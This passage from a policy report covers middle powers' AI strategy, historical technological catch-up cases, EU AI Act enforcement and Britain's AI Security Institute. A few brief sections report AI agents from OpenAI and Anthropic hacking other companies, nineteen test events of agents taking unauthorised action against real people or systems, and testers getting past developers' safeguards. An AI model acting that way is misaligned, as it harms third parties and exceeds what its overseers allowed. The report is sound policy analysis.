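The Netherlands has struggled even to protect ASML's existing business. *Mutarea SUA care ar lovi cea mai valoroasă companie din Europa* (Jucan, 2026) reports that its prime minister, Rob Jetten, called the American proposal "extremely unwise" on 2 December. Three days later, 葉 reported that members of Congress were still trying to add it to the annual defence bill before the end-of-year recess. Boekestijn thinks the Dutch government is far from ready to use ASML as he suggests.

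### Whether the money would do more here

Leicht recommends that governments buy only enough compute to run crucial services at home and concentrate on industries that AI progress depends on, borrowing if necessary. Few governments seem to plan this way. Liu and Turobov examined 117 policy documents for references to 137 elements of the supply chain. Four elements accounted for about a third of all references: public subsidy, standards bodies, the location of data, and specialised datasets. A third of the elements were never mentioned.

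Leicht's advice is persuasive for a country that already has a strong supplier. Dutch money spent on the next generation of lithography would help preserve a monopoly, while the same money spent on an AI model would produce one some distance behind the frontier. A country without such a supplier would need much longer to follow the advice.

Spending on suppliers, unlike spending on models, would increase the world's supply of AI chips by adding South Korean memory or Dutch chipmaking machines. If buyers divided the extra computing power as they have since 2022, about 72 percent of it would go to the United States. South Korea and the Netherlands would earn more from the AI boom, but their ministries would still need a model to run if Washington cut them off again.

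## What earlier attempts at technological catch-up suggest

Governments have paid for technological catch-up many times, in computers, chips, aircraft and satellites. Samsung led the world market ten years after making its first modern memory chip. France supported a national computer maker for about nine years, then merged it with the French arm of an American rival. The projects that succeeded sold their products abroad and could license the knowledge they lacked or hire people who had it. A newcomer to frontier AI can do some of that, but the cost of reaching the frontier is rising much faster, and the leading country is more willing to cut off supplies, than in those earlier cases. History isn't a reliable guide to the odds, though, because there are few comparable cases and people mostly remember the successes.

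### Theories of catching up

Much of the research on catch-up starts from the idea of a window of opportunity. *Catching up in technology* (Perez and Soete, 1988) divides the cost of entering an industry into fixed investment, missing knowledge and missing experience. Early in a technology's life, plants are small, nobody has much experience and a lot of the knowledge is public. Later, the leaders pull ahead in experience and the necessary investment grows. A new technology resets some of these costs, which gives latecomers a temporary chance to enter.

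If that is right, the best time to start building language models was probably around 2019. Google researchers had published the transformer, the design behind today's frontier models, two years earlier, and GPT-2 cost only about $50,000 to train. All three entry costs have risen steeply since then.

Lee and Lim (2001), in *Technological regimes, catching-up and leapfrogging*, studied when latecomers catch up in selected South Korean industries. A latecomer can follow the leader's path, skip a stage of it or create a new path. Its chances of catching up depend on the industry's "technological regime", which includes how often innovations arrive, how predictable they are and how easily outsiders can learn about them. AI's regime is mixed because innovations arrive constantly, but the gains from more compute have been fairly predictable, which gives a follower some idea of what to aim for.

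*Catch-up cycles and changes in industrial leadership* (Lee and Malerba, 2017) examines why leadership in some industries changes hands repeatedly. A latecomer can benefit from a new technology or a change in demand or policy, but only if it responds well and the leader doesn't. Motorola, for example, kept investing heavily in analogue mobile phones after digital ones arrived, and Nokia overtook it in 1998. Leaders that adopt new technology promptly tend to stay ahead, as Samsung has in memory chips since 1993.

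Such a window is much easier to identify afterwards. Lee and Malerba admit that an incumbent who sticks with an old technology may be choosing reasonably at the time, since new technologies often start out costlier and less reliable. Perez and Murray Leach (2021), in *Technological Revolutions*, go further and doubt that anyone can judge such frameworks as correct or incorrect, because each addresses a different question about history. The frameworks are of limited help to a minister deciding whether to invest this year.

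The American AI companies show few signs of Motorola's problem. OpenAI introduced reasoning models itself, and its rivals adopted them within months. The companies also don't have much old equipment to protect. Shin (2015), in *Dynamic Catch-Up Strategy, Capability Expansion and Changing Windows of Opportunity*, explains why this matters by comparing steel with memory chips. A latecomer in steel could build a modern plant while the leader was stuck with an old one. In memory chips, everyone had to replace their equipment with each new generation, so latecomers gained little by starting fresh. AI developers likewise need new chips every few years.

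In *Technology and the Rise of Great Powers* (2024), the political scientist Jeffrey Ding argues that a general-purpose technology, such as electricity, makes a country powerful mainly by spreading through its economy, and that leading an industry matters less. The United States overtook Britain in the late nineteenth century even though European firms led in much of chemistry and electrical engineering. Ding attributes this to America's many ordinary mechanical engineers, who spread machine-based manufacturing from one industry to another. Japan later took the lead in memory chips and consumer electronics, but computers spread more slowly through its economy than through America's, and it never overtook the United States.

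Ding's argument makes a good case for spending on adoption, but it concerns national productivity, not how a government can build a frontier model. He told ECIPE (2025), a Brussels think tank, that his book isn't an all-purpose explanation of why Britain became a great power. AI also differs from his historical examples because a company that rents an American model can lose access overnight, whereas a factory that bought an electric motor in 1900 could keep using it whatever the seller's government decided.

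### Memory chips

Memory chips are the most encouraging precedent, because the lead changed hands twice even though the technology moved quickly. A new generation arrived every three or four years, according to Shin, and each chip typically held four times as much data as the last. Capacity therefore grew 1.4- to 1.6-fold a year.

Japan overtook the United States in the early 1980s, shortly after its government's 1976–1980 project on very large-scale integration (VLSI), meaning chips with a great many components. Five competing companies, including NEC, Hitachi and Toshiba, shared research on manufacturing methods but developed their own products. The project cost about ¥70 billion ($300 million), of which the government paid roughly 40 percent. Lee and Malerba credit the project with building up the companies' knowledge and encouraging them to invest.

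Samsung entered the memory chip business in 1983 with a design licensed from the American company Micron. *FAB / VOL. II*, an online history of the chip industry, says the license cost "a few million dollars". It dates Samsung's first 64-kilobit samples to December 1983, about four years behind the leader, and its first one-megabit samples to July 1986, about two years behind. Samsung closed about two years of the gap in 31 months.

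The price of a 64-kilobit memory chip fell from $3.50 to $0.35 by 1985, and Samsung's accumulated chip losses passed $300 million by the end of 1986. The rest of the Samsung group covered these losses. Demand for personal computers surged in 1987 and the chip business became profitable, according to Asia Business Daily's *The Key Figures Behind Korea's D-RAM Success*. *The Evolution of Governance and the Growth Dynamics* (Kim, 1997) reports that Samsung's share of the memory market rose from almost zero in 1984 to 10.2 percent in 1993, enough to make it the world leader.

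Lee and Lim consider Korea's catch-up in chips an example of skipping stages. Shin disagrees, because neither the Japanese nor the Korean companies skipped a stage in the years when they took the lead. They compressed the stages by developing two generations of chips at once. Shin also thinks that fast, cheap mass production mattered more than developing new chips. Korean companies kept investing during slumps, when the established producers were cautious.

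South Korea became a leader in memory chips but still depended on foreign suppliers for other kinds. Memory made up 84.7 percent of its chip production in 1993 but only 27.5 percent of world demand for chips, and Korean companies had little presence in processors. In 1994, South Korea exported 90 percent of the chips it made and imported most of those it used.

### TSMC, Airbus and regional jets

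Taiwan found a way into the chip industry that didn't threaten the leaders. In 1976 a government research institute licensed an American company's chipmaking process and sent engineers to the United States to learn it. The government helped found TSMC in 1987 and supplied about 48 percent of its capital. The Dutch company Philips paid $58 million for 27.5 percent and also contributed technology. Its payment implies total capital of about $210 million. TSMC's founder, Morris Chang, had spent 25 years at Texas Instruments.

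TSMC made chips to other companies' designs and sold none of its own, so American designers became its customers instead of its competitors. Historians usually credit this business model, the licensed technology and Chang's experience for TSMC's success. K-Developedia, a South Korean development website, also cites Taiwan's openness to foreign investors. Even so, TSMC needed about three decades to overtake Intel in manufacturing technology.

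Airbus took about as long. France and West Germany agreed in 1969 to build a wide-body airliner and founded the company the following year. The aircraft went into service in 1974 but sold so badly that Airbus once went well over a year without an order. It didn't deliver more airliners than Boeing until 2003. After a ruling by the World Trade Organization, the American government counted $18 billion in subsidised European finance between 1968 and 2006. Most of this was launch aid, loans that Airbus had to repay only if the aircraft sold.

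European companies already knew how to build aircraft when Airbus began, and they could buy American engines. Airliners also improve slowly. An airline will buy a 20-year-old design if it is reliable and cheap to run, so a project that takes five years to deliver its first product can still sell it. Historians credit the governments' patience and a gap in the market for a large twin-engine aircraft on shorter routes for Airbus's success.

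Companies from two middle powers became world leaders in smaller jets. Canada's Bombardier took the lead in 1995, and Brazil's Embraer overtook it ten years later. Lee and Malerba attribute much of this to agreements between American airlines and pilots' unions, which effectively kept jets with more than 50 seats off many regional routes. The limit suited Bombardier's aircraft, and Embraer's larger jets benefited when the airlines and unions relaxed it. Boeing and Airbus had mostly left this segment alone. Frontier AI may not have a comparable one, since a general-purpose model can serve many specialised markets at once.

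### The Fifth Generation and the Plan Calcul

In 1982, soon after the VLSI project, Japan started the far more ambitious Fifth Generation Computer Systems project. It ran for more than a decade and cost about ¥54 billion ($400 million), nearly all of which the government paid. The aim was to build a new kind of computer that would use many processors in parallel to reason by logic, and would eventually understand ordinary language.

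Researchers in Japan's Fifth Generation Computer project built working machines, but hardly anyone wanted to buy them. Ordinary processors improved so quickly that a standard workstation could run the same kind of software at a fraction of the cost. In 1992 the government offered the project's software free to anyone. Historians mostly blame the early commitment to special hardware and logic programming. The project also trained many computer scientists, which its defenders consider its main result.

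The VLSI project had a much easier task than the Fifth Generation project, because its companies knew roughly what the next memory chip had to do and who would buy it, while the Fifth Generation project had to guess what computing would look like ten years later. A middle power that copies today's language models faces a task more like VLSI's. One that pursues a different route to advanced AI, hoping to avoid the cost of competing directly, takes a risk closer to the Fifth Generation's.

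France began the Plan Calcul in 1966 for reasons that have parallels today. General Electric had bought into the country's main computer maker, Machines Bull, and the US government had refused to license the sale of powerful American computers to the French nuclear weapons programme. The French government therefore created a national company, CII, and gave it hundreds of millions of francs in its first five years. CII's early machines included American designs made under licence, and its main customers were French ministries and state companies.

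CII never sold enough abroad to match IBM's research budget. It joined Siemens and Philips in a European alliance called Unidata in 1973, but the French government withdrew two years later and merged CII with Honeywell-Bull. Historians attribute CII's failure to its captive market, quarrels between its industrial owners and a change of French president. The plan did create the research institute now called Inria, whose Cyclades network influenced the design of the internet. The refusal that had helped to start the plan didn't stop the weapons programme, since France tested its hydrogen bomb in 1968, long before CII could have supplied a comparable computer.

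### Galileo

Europe built Galileo, its satellite navigation system, for a different reason from these projects. It already had free use of the American Global Positioning System (GPS) and no urgent need to surpass it, but the US military controlled GPS and, until May 2000, deliberately made the civilian signal less accurate. European governments approved Galileo's development in 2002, despite objections from the Pentagon. They planned to start services in 2008 and share the cost with private companies. The private consortium collapsed in 2007, the first services started in December 2016, and the cost exceeded €10 billion.

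Despite the delay, Galileo gives Europeans what its sponsors wanted, a way to navigate if the United States switched off GPS. GPS has also served as a backup for Galileo, since most users' devices relied on it when a fault shut Galileo down for almost a week in July 2019.

The project could survive an eight-year delay because the need for it had hardly changed. Ships that needed to know their position to within a few metres in 2008 still largely needed the same in 2016. The need for some uses of AI, such as translating court documents, is similarly stable, but a cyber-defence system that arrived eight years late would be useless.

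Galileo also shows how hard it is to remove every dependence. Russia's invasion of Ukraine ended European launches on Soyuz rockets, and Europe's own new rocket wasn't ready, so the American company SpaceX launched four Galileo satellites in 2024. Britain, which had helped pay for the system, lost access to its encrypted government signal after leaving the European Union. A shared system can protect its members from an outside power but may cut off a member that leaves.

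### Export controls before AI

During the Cold War, Western countries coordinated their restrictions on sales to the Soviet bloc through a committee called CoCom, which existed from 1949 to 1994. The Soviet Union responded partly by copying. In the late 1960s it decided to build computers compatible with IBM's System/360, and the first ones appeared around 1972, two years after IBM announced its next series. Copying saved the Soviet Union much of the cost of developing its own designs and software, but it also kept Soviet computing several years behind.

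East Germany's effort is a closer comparison with Samsung's because both tried to make the same product. The country made microelectronics a national priority in 1977 and spent at least 14 billion marks on it. Its intelligence services smuggled in designs and equipment that it couldn't buy. In September 1988, East German engineers presented a one-megabit memory chip to the country's leader, Erich Honecker, about two years after Samsung's first samples. They never managed to mass-produce it. Each chip cost far more to make than the world price, and the country had few customers outside the Soviet bloc.

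The controls weren't the only reason for this failure, since the planned economy had many problems of its own. But they kept East German engineers from working with foreign suppliers and customers, which Samsung's engineers did every day. Smuggled machines came without anyone to repair them or explain why so many of the chips were faulty.

Controls on encryption were much less successful. In the 1990s the United States treated strong encryption software as a weapon and generally let companies export only products with short, 40-bit keys. In 1995 a French researcher broke a message protected by such a key in eight days, using idle time on about 120 computers. Foreign customers could get strong encryption elsewhere. A 1999 survey from George Washington University found 805 encryption products from 35 countries outside the United States. The US government lifted most of the restrictions in January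 2000.

Encryption was hard to control because the mathematics was public, a few programmers could implement it, and it ran on any computer. Open-weight AI models resemble it in that nobody can recall them after publication. Training a new frontier model is more like making memory chips, because both require scarce equipment and a lot of practical experience. An American model that runs only on its developer's servers is easier to control than either, because the customer never receives a copy.

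### Comparing the cases with frontier AI

The table compares the cases on five features. It omits Galileo because Galileo was meant as a backup, which a government can have without overtaking the leader.

| Project | Speed of the frontier | Could it license or hire know-how? | Market | State funding for a decade? | Did the leader try to block it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Japanese memory chips (VLSI) | Fast | Yes | Home and export | No, four years for the project | Trade disputes | Took the lead |
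| South Korean memory chips | Fast | Yes | Mostly export | Disputed | Patent and trade disputes | Took the lead |
| TSMC | Fast | Yes | Mostly export | Yes | No | Took the lead, after 30 years |
| Airbus | Slow | Partly, and had its own | State airlines, then export | Yes | Trade disputes | Took the lead, after 33 years |
| Fifth Generation | Fast | Little existed | Almost none | Yes | No | Failed commercially |
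| Plan Calcul | Fairly fast | Yes | Mostly the state | Almost | Some sales refused | Partial failure |
| East German memory chips | Fast | Mostly by smuggling | Soviet bloc | Yes | Yes | Failed |
| National frontier AI projects | Very fast | Partly | Open but crowded | Too early to tell | Sometimes | Undecided |

Seven finished cases are too few to show which feature mattered most, particularly since four of them come from the chip industry. But they show that long-term state funding wasn't enough, since East Germany and the Fifth Generation project both had it. The clearest difference is that all four successful efforts sold to customers who could compare their products with the leader's, while the other three had mainly captive customers or almost none. Exports may partly result from success, however, since a bad product is hard to sell abroad.

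AI differs most from the successful cases in how fast the frontier moves. By a common rule of thumb, the cost of a leading chip plant doubled about every four years, so it would have risen nearly sixfold over the ten years Samsung needed to catch up. The cost of leading AI has been more than doubling each year, and even doubling would raise it about a thousandfold over ten years. Growth will almost certainly slow before then, but a government can't plan on taking ten years to catch up if costs keep rising at anything like the present pace.

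Rapid obsolescence alone didn't stop Samsung, whose chips at one point lost 90 percent of their price. An AI model that isn't updated loses roughly the same share of its demand in a year. But a newcomer to AI needs more money to survive. Samsung's $300 million of losses would be about $900 million today, which is about what Anthropic spent on compute every eight or nine days in the third quarter of 2026.

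Know-how is easier to obtain than the leading developers' secrecy suggests. Woodward and Rogoyski recall the claim, in a Google memo leaked in 2023, that there was "no moat" around AI developers. Chinese companies publish model weights and some of their methods. A government could also try to buy a struggling developer's knowledge, as Samsung did when it bought Micron's design. Microsoft did something similar in 2024, when it hired most of the staff of the AI start-up Inflection and paid the company about $650 million, largely for a licence. Several middle powers could afford such a deal, but the US government might well block it if the start-up was American.

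An AI developer can reach foreign customers easily, since software needs no shipping and a business can often switch models by changing a few lines of code. But a newcomer would find it harder to compete on price than memory chip makers did, because a cheaper chip did the same job as an expensive one. AI customers often pay more for a better model, and some models are free. A government can guarantee sales to its own ministries, as France did for CII, but those sales wouldn't show whether anyone else wanted the product.

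American policy towards newcomers is now more restrictive than it was towards Samsung but less restrictive than it was towards East Germany. Middle powers allied with the United States can buy its chips and usually its models. None of the four successes depended on equipment that the leader had recently threatened to withhold. AI may also speed up the leaders' own research much more directly than memory chips and airliners did.

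A slump could give latecomers a better chance to catch up. South Korea's steelmaker POSCO bought modern equipment cheaply after the second oil shock, when established steel companies were less reluctant to sell technology. A loss of investor confidence in AI would probably make chips and experienced researchers cheaper too, and slow the frontier's advance. A government with money in reserve could then buy what it can't afford now. The American companies with the largest cash reserves could do the same, so the opportunity might not last long.

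### Which projects people remember

*How Middle Powers Can Survive the AI Race* (Phillips-Robins, Tawil and Winter-Levy, 2026) supports its case for early investment by citing Taiwan's chips and China's electric vehicles as big bets that paid off. Both did, but examples like these can make success look more common than it is. Suppose governments start 50 projects and five succeed. If historians write about every success but only a fifth of the failures, readers will find five successes and nine failures, and will put the success rate at 36 percent instead of the actual 10 percent.

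The theories have a similar bias toward successful cases. Shin points out that Alexander Gerschenkron, whose work on nineteenth-century Europe shaped this field, based his framework on successful latecomers, so it couldn't explain failures. Lee and Malerba cover failed attempts in principle, and give Irish software as an example, but the lead changed hands at least once in all six industries they examine in detail. Including processors would have given a different impression, since Shin found that American companies had led that market from 1971 to 2015, when he was writing.

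Philips and Siemens are a useful check on the lessons from Samsung. From 1984 to 1989, they tried to catch up in memory chips with money from the Dutch and German governments. Siemens licensed a one-megabit design from Toshiba. Both companies could sell abroad, and no foreign government tried to stop them. They resembled Samsung on most of the features in the table, yet Philips abandoned its part of the effort in 1990 and Europe never took the lead. Licensed technology and open markets may be necessary for catching up, but they aren't sufficient.

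The effect of industrial subsidies is hard to measure because planners choose which industries to support. A policy looks more effective than it was if they choose industries that were about to grow anyway, and less effective if they choose ones that private investors have rejected.

### Whether state money caused the successes

Researchers disagree about how much government support contributed to technological catch-up, even for Samsung, the best-documented case. Lee and Malerba write that the South Korean government doubted the industry's prospects and did little to help Samsung enter. K-Developedia describes a top-down policy that favoured large conglomerates with direct financial support and protection. *From Assembly Lines to Global Dominance* (Kim, 2026), an article in a Korean culture magazine, credits a combination of government support, private investment and skilled people.

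Part of the disagreement is about timing. Kang (2011), in *The Shifting Role of the State*, found that the form of government support for chips changed gradually over the decades. Another part is about whether to count indirect help. Even if officials were sceptical about memory chips, years of state support had helped build the conglomerates, and Samsung's chip business survived 1986 only because its parent group could absorb the losses. Protecting the home market probably mattered less. Semiconductor Digest reports that South Korea had an 8 percent tariff on imported chips, but a tariff does little for an industry that exports 90 percent of its output.

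Samsung also benefited from a dispute between its two main rivals, the United States and Japan. In 1986 the two countries agreed to limit price competition in memory chips, which kept prices higher just as Korean companies were expanding. Kim (1997) attributes Samsung's success to the combination of this agreement, the South Korean state and the conglomerates, and warns other countries against trying to copy it. Consistent with this, Binz et al. (2020) found that the effect of catch-up policies differed from one clean technology industry to another.

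The case for state money is strongest for Airbus. European governments financed most of the development of its first airliner when private investors would not, and kept paying through years of poor sales. Yet $18 billion over 38 years is only about $470 million a year, before adjusting for inflation. In the base case of the earlier cost estimate, a budget of that size would keep a developer one year behind the AI frontier next year, but not the year after.

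## Whether middle powers shape the rules for frontier AI

A government that can't afford to stay near the frontier may still influence the companies that lead it. Middle powers have tried to do so by regulating a large market, by testing models and by bringing other governments together. None of this requires a frontier model of their own or much computing power. The European Union has the strongest legal powers, and most leading American developers have signed its code of practice, but there is little evidence that they train their models differently as a result. The clearer examples of developers changing their safeguards involve a British testing institute with a budget of about £60 million a year.

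### What the AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act of 2024 created a legal category for general-purpose AI models. Any company that offers one in the EU has to document it, give information to businesses that build on it and have a policy for complying with European copyright law. Developers of models that the Act treats as posing "systemic risk" also have to attack their own models to find weaknesses, reduce the risks they find, report serious incidents and protect the models from theft.

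These duties took effect in August 2025, and the European Commission gained the power to enforce them a year later. According to WSGR Data Advisor (2026), the Commission can demand documents, get access to a model for testing, require corrections and impose fines of up to €15 million or 3 percent of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. It can also restrict a model's access to the European market, as Stan (2026) reported in *The EU can now inspect AI models, block market access*.

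The leading developers could afford the fines. Anthropic's third-quarter revenue was equivalent to about $68 billion a year, so a fine of 3 percent of annual revenue would be roughly $2 billion, about what the company lost every eight days that quarter. Exclusion from the European market would be a much more serious penalty.

A voluntary code of practice sets out how developers of general-purpose models can comply with the EU's AI Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, OpenAI and Mistral have signed all of it, and xAI has signed only the safety chapter, according to the European Commission's *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025). Meta refused to sign because, its head of global affairs, Joel Kaplan, said, the code created legal uncertainty and went far beyond the Act (Euronews, 2025). DeepSeek, Alibaba and Moonshot AI aren't listed as signatories either. The code therefore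 covers most of the best closed models but not the best open-weight ones, though the Act still applies to any developer that offers a model in Europe.

Companies had practical reasons to sign the EU code of practice. Signatories could expect lighter scrutiny and smaller fines, according to *AI developers see EU code of practice confirmed, initial signatories released* (Bertuzzi, 2025). The American government accused the Commission of forcing American companies to sign, which suggests that they were under real pressure.

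The code has limited legal force. Schwab and colleagues explain that a developer can use it as evidence of compliance, but that only a formal European standard would create a legal presumption of compliance. No such standard exists yet for general-purpose models. In 2026 the EU also removed the Commission's power to extend a code to companies that hadn't signed it.

### What the EU delayed

That change was part of the Digital Omnibus, a set of amendments that took effect in July 2026. The amendments mainly delayed the rules for "high-risk" uses of AI, such as hiring and credit scoring. Many of those rules were due to apply from August 2026, but Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026) gives new dates in December 2027 and 2028.

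The delay mostly helps companies that build or use AI for sensitive decisions. It didn't affect enforcement of the rules for general-purpose models, so the Act stayed on schedule for frontier developers. The amendments also gave the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, sole responsibility for supervising products that a developer builds on its own model, according to CADE's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Regulation enters into force* (2026).

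The EU's AI Office sent its first formal requests for information on 24 August, three weeks after it gained the power to do so (Mätzler, *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*). A harder case soon followed, after AI agents from OpenAI and Anthropic had hacked other companies. *EU's AI rules face first enforcement test over lab incidents* (Euronews, 2026) described this case as the first test of the rules, and *'AI must remain under human direction'* (Constantin, 2026) reported that lawyers disagreed about how far the AI Act reaches.

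The Commission asked both companies how many incidents there had been, where they had affected the EU and what the companies had changed since. It was still collecting information in late November, according to *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115* (Uuk, 2026), so it is too early to know whether it would fine a frontier developer or restrict its model. Leicht expects such enforcement to be politically fragile.

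Uuk also describes an open letter in which researchers, campaigners and two members of the European Parliament point out that the Act's most demanding duties depend on what developers declare about themselves. They ask the EU to build the capacity to check developers' compute figures and test results. The Commission has promised to fund a European testing capacity by 2027. Public investment in this capacity would probably add most to the EU's influence, and it would require engineers and a modest number of chips rather than a gigafactory.

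### Evidence on the Brussels effect

European rules can spread through products that companies sell worldwide, which is called the "Brussels effect". In AI, this is most likely when a rule changes the model itself. The safety chapter of the code could spread this way.

It is hard to show that the code caused any such change, though. Anthropic published its first policy on severe risks in September 2023 and OpenAI followed that December, more than a year and a half before the code. Both companies may have signed the code partly because it described things they already did. No frontier developer is publicly known to have retrained a model, or held one back worldwide, to satisfy the AI Act.

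A company can also respond to European rules by restricting use of its models there. In 2024, after complaining about unpredictable regulation, Meta wrote a licence for its Llama 3.2 image-reading models that excluded companies based in the EU. The rules had no obvious effect on the models themselves.

Other governments have copied parts of the Act, which would be a weaker form of influence. South Korea is the only other jurisdiction in Schwab and colleagues' sample whose definitions include a capability threshold and a power to designate particular models. Elsewhere, governments have borrowed the EU's category of high-risk uses but not its category for general-purpose models. A Chilean expert told the researchers that the government's draft law closely followed the EU's. But the bill has been in Chile's legislature since 2024, and the administration that took office in March 2026 hasn't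 supported it.

California's law for frontier developers doesn't closely follow the EU's AI Act. It has a higher compute threshold, and its duties concern "catastrophic risk" and "critical safety incidents", neither of which has a direct equivalent in the Act. The largest American developers are based in California, so they have to comply with its law whatever the EU does.

The EU has some influence over frontier developers, but the evidence is mostly that they have signed documents and answered questionnaires. They did so because of the size of the EU's market, not its spending on AI.

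### Twenty jurisdictions, few binding rules

Few other middle powers have tried to impose binding rules on model developers. For an August 2026 study, Schwab and colleagues searched the official texts of twenty jurisdictions for rules on assessing severe risks, testing models, banning dangerous uses or abilities, and reporting serious incidents. They recorded both existing and missing rules, and outside experts checked the findings for each jurisdiction. The researchers found 101 relevant documents, including laws, strategies and unpassed bills.

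Sixteen of the twenty had provisions on at least three of the four subjects, but only 22 percent of the provisions were in binding law. The EU alone had binding rules on all four. Japan and Kenya also covered all four, but neither had any binding rules. South Africa had no qualifying provisions.

Only the EU and South Korea have economy-wide laws in force that require developers to assess the risks of their models. Because the sample counts France and Germany separately from the EU, these laws cover four of the twenty jurisdictions. South Korea's law doesn't list weapons of mass destruction or loss of control among the risks to assess.

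Rules on testing follow the same pattern. Of 136 provisions on testing models or checking claims about them, six are in binding law, and at most two of those apply to the company that built the model. One is in the EU's AI Act. The study is inconsistent about the other, which is in South Korea's Act. The detailed findings include it, but according to the abstract, no jurisdiction outside the EU imposes such a duty. The table groups most of the sampled jurisdictions by their approach to testing.

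| Approach to testing | Jurisdictions | Can anyone compel the developer to act? |
|---|---|---|
| Binding duty on developers | European Union, possibly South Korea | Yes |
| The government tests models or sets tests for its suppliers | United Kingdom, Japan, Canada | No, except as a customer |
| Published methods that companies may use | Singapore, India | No |
| Existing regulators or public buyers apply their own powers | Australia, United Arab Emirates | Rarely, since the rules mostly cover users |
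| Bills that would bind developers | Brazil, Chile, Kenya, Nigeria | Not unless they pass |

Spending on AI doesn't explain which governments have binding rules. Japan and the United Arab Emirates are the biggest spenders in the CNAS index, yet neither has an economy-wide law that requires frontier developers to assess or test their models. The EU adopted its AI Act before it chose anyone to build a gigafactory. South Korea has both a law and a national model programme, but one case isn't enough to show that the programme made the law possible.

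The study may make the EU look somewhat better than it should, because the researchers based their categories partly on the AI Act. They acknowledge that this partly explains the EU's full coverage. They also studied what the texts require, but informal pressure can matter more. A Japanese expert told them that companies understand ministry guidance to mean "obey". Such guidance is less likely to work on a company in San Francisco than on one in Tokyo.

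Many governments have paid to observe frontier models without taking powers over them. Eleven of the jurisdictions have a body that evaluates AI, but only the European AI Office can act on what it finds.

### What Britain's testing institute gets for its money

The best-known of these bodies is Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI), which the government set up in 2023. Its budget was £66 million in 2025/26, and DSIT (2025), the ministry responsible for it, planned £60 million a year from 2026/27 to 2029/30. In October 2026 the government added £120 million, according to HM Treasury's *Chancellor unveils Britain’s ambitious plan for AI* (2026). If the new money covers the same four years, the average rises to about £90 million a year.

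AISI tests leading systems before public release. In late 2024 it tested an upgraded version of Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet and, with its American counterpart, OpenAI's o1. In April 2026 it showed that Anthropic's Claude Mythos could exploit security weaknesses. Liz Kendall, then technology secretary, said other countries were "extremely interested" in learning from this work, according to Reuters' *UK to work with other 'middle powers' on AI security, minister says* (2026).

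The institute has no legal right to any of this access. Developers choose which models to submit, and the institute can't make them change anything, though they have sometimes made changes voluntarily. In September 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic both said they had strengthened their safeguards after the institute found ways around them. Those fixes applied to products sold worldwide, so they come closer to the strong form of influence than anything the AI Act has demonstrably achieved.

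These changes are only limited evidence of the institute's influence. The companies described the changes themselves, and they had their own reasons to fix faults that could embarrass them. There is also no public case of the institute's results stopping or delaying the release of a frontier model, and a developer that disagreed with its findings could ignore them.

The institute can also assess models from outside this circle, as it did with Kimi K3 in July 2026. Moonshot released the model on 16 July and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. AISI and the American Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI) published their results on 23 July, so governments had an independent estimate of its hacking ability before anyone could download it. Kimi K3 was far behind the best American models, but it completed an average of 17 of the 32 steps in a simulated attack, compared with 11 for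 the previous open-weight leader, GLM-5.2.

The assessment was quick but narrow. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026) explains that the model's hosting limited which tests could be run, and that the overall score came from a single set of 41 tasks. The testers also found that Kimi K3's safeguards didn't stop it from attempting attacks, but Moonshot still published the weights. The assessment was useful to people defending computer networks, but it had no visible effect on the developer.

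All this costs far less than competing at the frontier. The institute's planned budget is about $80 million a year. Britain has set aside up to £750 million for a new supercomputer in Edinburgh, according to Times Higher Education's *Reeves uplifts Aria budget to £1 billion and funds AI courses*. That would fund the institute for more than twelve years. The $38 billion cost of a typical one-gigawatt data centre would fund it for well over 400. A year's budget would buy chips equivalent to about 2,700 H100s, less than 0.2% of the capacity of the world's largest site.

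Testing needs some compute, but dozens or hundreds of chips are enough for much of it. For closed models, the developer usually runs the model and gives testers access. Testers can run open-weight models themselves. Kimi K3's 2.8 trillion parameters take up 1.4 terabytes at four bits each, which fits in the memory of two servers with eight H200 chips each (about 2.3 terabytes in total). Long tests with many agents need more compute. The institute has also had priority access to Britain's public AI computers, so its budget understates the compute it uses.

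Skilled people are probably harder to find than chips. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) could recruit in London, where Google DeepMind is based, and hired Geoffrey Irving, who had worked on safety at DeepMind and OpenAI. A government without a frontier laboratory nearby might need to pay more or borrow British expertise. Mistakes in testing can also be serious. During tests in 2026, AISI recorded nineteen events in which AI agents took unauthorised action against real people or systems.

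Britain still lacks secure access to models despite its expertise. American officials refused Britain's request for an exemption from the June order, although its institute had tested Anthropic's models for years.

### From Bletchley to Manchester

Britain can also claim influence for persuading rival governments to discuss frontier AI together. It hosted the first AI safety summit, at Bletchley Park in 2023, and three more followed in other countries.

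| Summit | Main result | United States and China |
|---|---|---|
| Bletchley Park, November 2023 | Declaration on the risks of frontier AI | Both signed |
| Seoul, May 2024 | Safety promises from 16 companies, and cooperation between testing institutes | The United States signed the ministers' statement, China didn't |
| Paris, February 2025 | Declaration on inclusive and sustainable AI | China signed, the United States didn't |
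| New Delhi, February 2026 | Voluntary declaration on spreading the benefits of AI | Both endorsed it |

Of the four summits, Seoul had the most visible effect on developers. The companies promised to publish policies for managing severe risks before the next summit. Meta published its first such policy in February 2025, a few days before the Paris meeting, and xAI published a draft that week. The timing makes it likely that the summit influenced them. But nobody had the power to judge whether the policies were adequate, and a company could rewrite its policy later. The EU's code made the Seoul promises more useful because it calls for similar policies from signatories, gives a regulator the right to examine them, and applies in a large market.

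The later summits moved away from safety. Britain joined the United States in refusing to sign the Paris declaration, as Prabhakar, R S and colleagues (2026) note in *An Evaluation Framework for National AI Regulation*. In New Delhi, the American delegation endorsed the summit's declaration but rejected global governance of AI outright.

Britain now wants to return to the subject of control. On 30 November 2026, Prime Minister Andy Burnham proposed a "Manchester Compact", which he hopes to agree during Britain's 2027 G20 presidency. The Prime Minister's Office, in *Prime Minister Andy Burnham* (2026), lists four guardrails: people should be able to tell when AI is going wrong and step in, developers should be open about risks and incidents, independent experts should check how developers manage those risks, and the public should be confident that AI does good. AISI is to publish proposals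 for international standards before the G20 meets in Miami.

Independent checks are the most concrete of the four guardrails, and Britain already knows how to do them. The promise of human control is harder to keep. AISI says that current safety methods have "significant limitations" and that there is no reliable proof they will work on more powerful systems, according to The Straits Times' *Britain’s Burnham warns AI could outpace human control, calls for global action* (2026). A government could therefore promise human control in good faith without knowing how to achieve it.

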